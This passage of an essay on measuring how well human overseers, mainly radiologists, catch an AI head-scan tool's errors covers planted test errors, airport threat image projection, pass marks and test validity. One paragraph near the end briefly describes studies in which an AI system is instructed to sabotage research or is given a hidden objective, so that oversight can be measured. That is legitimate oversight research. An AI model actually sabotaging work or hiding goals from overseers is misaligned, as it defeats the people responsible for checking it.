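| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 12 | 3% | 80% | nearly 100% |

With 29 errors, more than three-quarters of overseers who catch 95% of errors would fail. The hospital could let them try again, but each extra attempt gives weaker candidates another chance to pass by luck. It would be better to extend the test for people who narrowly fail, under rules set beforehand.

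Measuring the false alarm rate takes many cases too. To show that a radiologist rejects fewer than 5% of correct outputs, the hospital needs to test them on 59 correct outputs and see no false alarms. To show a rate below 1%, it needs 299 correct outputs, again with no false alarms.

These figures assume that the examples are a fair sample of the failures and that catching one doesn't make catching the next any more or less likely. Thirty scans with nearly identical bleeds would break the second assumption, since a radiologist who recognises one will probably recognise them all. If the hospital divides 29 errors among five kinds of failure, it will have about six of each. Catching all six shows only that the hit rate for that kind is above 61%, so most of the examples should be of the most harmful failures.

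### The effect of a raised error rate

A test with 29 errors among 100 outputs takes an afternoon, but it probably overstates the hit rate, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Accuracy on such a test is also misleading. Suppose half of the outputs in a test are wrong, and an overseer rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The overseer raises accuracy from 50% to 87.5%. If the overseer had the same rejection rates on the job, where 1% of outputs are wrong, they would correct 8 errors in every 1,000 outputs and spoil about 50 correct answers. The hospital should therefore calculate the expected results at the natural error rate before deciding that an overseer is useful.

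A hospital could use two tests. The first would be short and contain many errors, to show whether the radiologist can recognise each kind of failure. The second would mix planted errors into ordinary work over several months, to show whether the radiologist still catches them when errors are rare. A radiologist who does well on the first test and badly on the second probably needs better working conditions more than more training.

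If the hospital planted one miss for every 50 unflagged scans, a radiologist would see 29 planted misses in 1,450 scans. Even this would more than double the natural error rate of about one in seventy, and might make radiologists more alert than usual. If so, the measured hit rate would apply only while the hospital kept planting errors.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with planting errors in live work. Threat image projection (TIP) adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A message also appears when the screener misses a fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger,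 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of threat image projection (TIP) data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding fictional threats were also better at finding real items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

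This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a skill that people use at work. An earlier study by other researchers gave less clear results, with a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than the TIP hit rate. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats to find 90% of real ones. TIP therefore seems better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will miss.

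Some fictional threats are too easy to find because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 bag images to 83 professional screeners, with and without the threats. About one threat image in six had a visible fault, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The odd angles made threats easier to find, but without them the miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out simple bags, which a real attacker would presumably avoid, had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

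Screeners can also learn the planted images. Each of the airport's collections contained about 1,000 images, with each threat shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

A hospital would face the same objection if it kept testing radiologists on the same scans. It should regularly retire old scans, keep some for tests only, and compare radiologists' scores on new and familiar ones. If they do much better on the familiar scans, they have learned those particular scans.

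Another serious gap in this airport's data is the lack of a usable false-alarm rate. The system counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids. Screeners who became more willing to reject bags would therefore have appeared to improve. Systems that show complete images of prepared bags can avoid this problem by including some bags without a threat.

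### Planting errors without harming patients

A hospital should not remove a flag from a new patient's scan, because that could delay treatment for a bleed. It could instead add old scans to the radiologist's list under invented names, and have the system identify each one as a test before the report leaves the department. Researchers have shown that this is possible by adding old mammograms to a screening service's normal work.

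Reading planted scans of fictional patients takes radiologists' time away from real ones. The hospital could pause planting them when many urgent scans are waiting, but then the test would leave out the hours when radiologists are most likely to miss something. A simulated busy shift could test how they perform under that pressure.

Planting can also create a false sense of safety. When the system reveals that a bag's threat was fictional, or that the bag contains no fictional threat, screeners may assume the bag is harmless. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests as well. A radiologist who has just found a planted bleed might relax for the next few scans, so the intervals between planted cases should be unpredictable.

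### Normal time pressure and tools

People certified to do a job often fail realistic tests of it. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), from EPRI, an American power industry research institute, reviewed tests of inspectors who look for hidden cracks in equipment such as nuclear plant piping. Usually, fewer than half of experienced, certified inspectors passed on the first attempt, although the tests simulated their normal work and some of the cracked parts came from real plants. An easier test would have reassured employers without improving the inspectors' ability to find cracks.

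Radiologists should therefore use their normal screens, with the patient's history and earlier scans available. They should face the usual interruptions and as many waiting cases as on an ordinary shift. Some sessions should take place at night if the hospital expects people to oversee the tool then. The test should record how long they take but give no points for speed because, as Peh and colleagues point out about their own test, the fastest candidate is always the one who sends the AI's output without reading it.

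Pilots' simulator checks show how to test responses to dangerous failures. Airlines regularly have pilots handle an engine failure or another emergency in a simulator while an examiner watches. Nobody can get hurt, and the examiner sees what pilots do after they notice the problem. A hospital could simulate a lost connection to the head-scan tool during a busy session and see whether the radiologist notices, reads the scans unaided and alerts someone.

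But simulator checks mostly cover anticipated emergencies, and pilots know during them that something is about to go wrong. The European Union's data protection supervisor attributes the loss of Air France Flight 447 partly to pilots' lack of training in handling that kind of emergency without automated help. A check can reveal such a gap only if it includes that kind of emergency.

Manufacturers of medical devices run usability tests to find flaws in a device's design. They ask typical users to perform the most important tasks in realistic conditions, and investigate every mistake to see whether the design caused it. Guidance from the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 succeed at a task, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least about 82% of such users would. A test of this size may be enough to expose a bad display, but it reveals little about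 one particular radiologist. The provider of an AI tool could run such a test before selling the tool, but each hospital would still have to check its own staff.

### Scoring what the radiologist does

A single score combining flagged and unflagged scans can be badly misleading. The evaluation of RAPID ICH implies that the tool found about 55 of 63 bleeds. A radiologist who rejected every flag and accepted every unflagged scan would reject 203 of the tool's 211 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 96%, and only about 9% of its correct ones. Their d′ would be about 3.1, higher than overseer A's 2.6, but all 63 patients with a bleed would go undiagnosed.

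Peh and colleagues recommend looking for such shortcuts before anyone takes a test. They simulated candidates who copied the AI's answers, and only one of 155 attempts reached their passing standard. The hospital can check the head-scan test in the same way, by scoring simple rules such as "accept everything", "reject everything" and "reject every flag". If any of these rules passes, the scoring is wrong.

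The test should also record whether the radiologist wrote the right diagnosis and told the right person, because noticing an error is only part of the job. Suppose the tool marks harmless calcium and overlooks a bleed nearby. A radiologist who rejects the mark but reports a normal scan leaves the patient in danger. The test should count this as a correct rejection followed by a wrong action.

A short question afterwards can show whether an overseer caught a failure through knowledge or luck. In Peh and colleagues' test, candidates submit their work, then answer questions about it with the AI switched off. When programming courses used a similar method, roughly one student in three had trouble explaining the program they had submitted, though many of these programs had passed all their tests. The hospital could ask radiologists to explain a few of their decisions without seeing the tool's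 output. A radiologist who rejected a flag because "it's usually wrong" has not recognised the error.

The same radiologists should also read some comparable scans without the tool. These readings, along with the tool's own results, would show whether radiologists using the tool do better than either alone. If radiologists find more bleeds without the tool, a high hit rate in the main test would be a poor reason to keep the tool.

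### Setting the pass mark

NASA requires 90% detection for the cracks that matter most, but there is nothing special about 90%. A hospital should choose its own figure from the harm that missed errors would do:

required hit rate = 1 − (misses it can tolerate ÷ errors it expects)

Suppose the tool leaves 7,000 scans unflagged in a year, and 100 of them show a bleed that the radiologists have to find. If the hospital can tolerate no more than five misses a year, the radiologists need a hit rate of at least 95%. To show that they meet it, they would have to catch all 59 errors planted in a test, or pass a longer test that allows some misses.

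The hospital has to judge how many missed bleeds are tolerable, because no formula can determine the number. One defensible limit is the number radiologists would miss without the tool, so that introducing it leaves no more patients with an undiagnosed bleed. The hospital also needs a limit for false alarms. If radiologists wrongly doubted 5% of the 6,900 scans without a bleed, they would cause 345 unnecessary follow-ups a year.

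Examiners often use the Angoff method instead to set pass marks. Judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to get each question right, then add up the estimates. People can reach the resulting mark, but barely competent radiologists may miss more bleeds than the hospital can accept. If hardly anyone can reach the mark based on harm, the hospital should change the display, add a second reader or stop using the tool, because lowering the mark would not protect patients.

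Good results on easy cases should not make up for a dangerous mistake. Medical students take practical exams in which they treat actors who play patients. At one school, many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to the patient's safety. Peh and colleagues therefore limit the result of anyone who makes an error that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. The hospital could identify such errors by having several radiologists read the test scans without the tool. If all of them find a bleed easily, a radiologist who agrees with the tool when it misses that bleed should not pass that part of the test, however many false flags they reject.

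### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if the same person would get a similar score on another version of it. Scores on practical tasks vary a good deal, because people who do well on one task often do badly on the next. More tasks make the score more stable. If a test becomes k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

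Reliability runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they are entirely real. In the first half-year of Buser and colleagues' data, 93 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They estimated that reaching 0.9 would take 357 threats per screener, almost four times as many. They recommend at least 0.8 when results have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory training.

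Reliability can fall because everyone is doing well. By the last half-year, the screeners' hit rates were so high and so similar that 189 threats were needed for a reliability of 0.7. Low reliability matters if an employer wants to rank people. A hospital mainly needs to know whether each radiologist is above the pass mark, so the margin of error around each person's hit rate matters more.

Validity concerns what the scores allow the hospital to conclude. Peh and colleagues divide this into four steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

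- Scoring: the marks reflect the radiologist's decisions, not the tool's accuracy.
- Generalisation: the radiologist would do about as well on other scans with the same kinds of failure.
- Extrapolation: the radiologist would do about as well on an ordinary shift.
- Decision: the pass mark separates people who are fit to oversee the tool from people who are not.

The evidence for their own test supports only the scoring and, in part, the pass mark, and all of it comes from simulated candidates. Buser and colleagues used covert tests to get some evidence of extrapolation, meaning that test scores reflect performance on the job. A hospital could check for this by comparing its radiologists' test scores with the bleeds they missed that later scans revealed. There may be too few missed bleeds to judge individual radiologists, but if high scorers as a group miss as many as low scorers, the test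 is measuring the wrong thing.

Results may not transfer to another hospital. Even within one hospital, a person's score on head scans is weak evidence of how well they would oversee a tool for chest X-rays. The certificate should name the tool, its version and the failures that the test covered.

### Updates and unknown failures

An update can make a test obsolete. Peh and colleagues found that small changes can have large effects on language models. When they added six facts to one task, the model's rate of a particular mistake fell from nine in ten to four in ten. They therefore recommend rechecking every question after any change of model.

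The hospital could run its archived scans through the new version of the head-scan tool and list the outputs that changed. Radiologists would only need to judge the changed cases. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes, the old test results probably still apply. If it has started to miss a kind of bleed, radiologists need a new test that includes examples of that bleed.

People need retesting even when the tool stays the same. EPRI reports that an average of only 57% of nuclear inspectors passed when they had to requalify in finding one type of crack. Staff at the US nuclear regulator questioned whether inspectors kept up their skills over the three years between tests. EPRI suggests annual practice or training as an alternative to stricter requalification.

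A hospital can't plant a failure that nobody has imagined, but it can test how radiologists handle failures that are new to them. It could leave one kind of known failure out of their training and include it in the test, or use mistakes from another company's tool. Radiologists who catch these are probably checking the scans for themselves rather than just looking for familiar faults. Passing the test doesn't prove they would catch the next unexpected failure, so the hospital also needs a way for them to report anything odd.

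### Making tests affordable

Small clinics may not have enough scans, experts or time to build such a test. NASA had a similar problem because testing every inspector is expensive, so it publishes standard sizes for the largest cracks that most qualified inspectors might miss with a given method. Inspectors who use the standard methods don't each have to prove what they can detect.

The provider of a head-scan tool could likewise spare clinics most of the work by running one large study, publishing the radiologists' hit rate for each kind of failure, and supplying tested examples. A clinic whose staff and patients resembled those in the study could then run a shorter local check.

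The short check would have limits. Ten planted errors are enough to expose a radiologist who accepts everything, and one with a hit rate of 50% would have about one chance in a thousand of catching all ten. But a radiologist with a hit rate of 80% would catch all ten about 11% of the time. Clinics could combine their results to judge how well radiologists do on average, but the average could be good even if one of them misses most of the errors.

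If even a short check of its overseers is too expensive, a clinic should consider whether it can afford the tool. If it cannot test them, it should not rely on them as the main protection against a failure that could kill someone.

### A test for system approval

The committee that approves the head-scan tool has to spot different failures from the radiologist. Its test should consist of files like those it normally receives, with trial results, examples of errors and the provider's description of the tool. Some systems would be sound, and others would have a planted defect:

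- The trial left out older patients, who make up most of the hospital's cases.
- Some of the scans used to test the tool had also been used to train it.
- The tool relies on a label in the image that shows which hospital took it.
- False flags doubled after an update, but the summary gives only the yearly average.

The committee would approve each system, reject it or ask for more information, and give its reasons. A request for information should earn credit if the answer would reveal the defect. But a committee that asks for more information about every system should get no more credit than a radiologist who rejects every flag.

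US government investigators ran a covert test of this kind on ethics boards, which decide whether researchers may try new treatments on people. They invented a company, a researcher and a risky device for use after surgery, and applied to three boards (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, they based the device on a real product that had been withdrawn after harming patients.

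One board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. The application falsely stated that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board did not check, although a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no clearance. The other two boards rejected the application. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application, and a member of the other called it the riskiest thing they had seen while serving on the board.

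The investigation showed that a dangerous application could get through, but three boards are too few to show how often. It also included no sound application, so we can't tell whether the two boards that rejected the device would have rejected a good one too. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that the board that approved the device soon closed. If one wrong approval can close a committee, its members have a strong reason to reject anything doubtful, including systems that would help patients. Hospitals would learn more if they tested boards regularly and used the results to improve procedures.

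AI companies could test their own oversight in a similar way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measuring how many attempts the company's oversight detects, but notes that this doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work. It also mentions experiments in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and another team tries to find it. The second team's task is close to an approval committee's, provided that some of the models have no hidden objective.

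A committee cannot review 29 defective systems as quickly as a radiologist can read 29 scans. If it reviewed five defective and five sound systems, a perfect result would show only that it catches more than 55% of such defects. That would still be good evidence of some skill, because a committee that knew there were five of each and guessed would sort all ten correctly only once in 252 attempts. Several hospitals could share the files and combine their results to find which defects committees usually miss. A hospital could then add a check for those defects to its approval procedure, such as asking for separate results for older patients.
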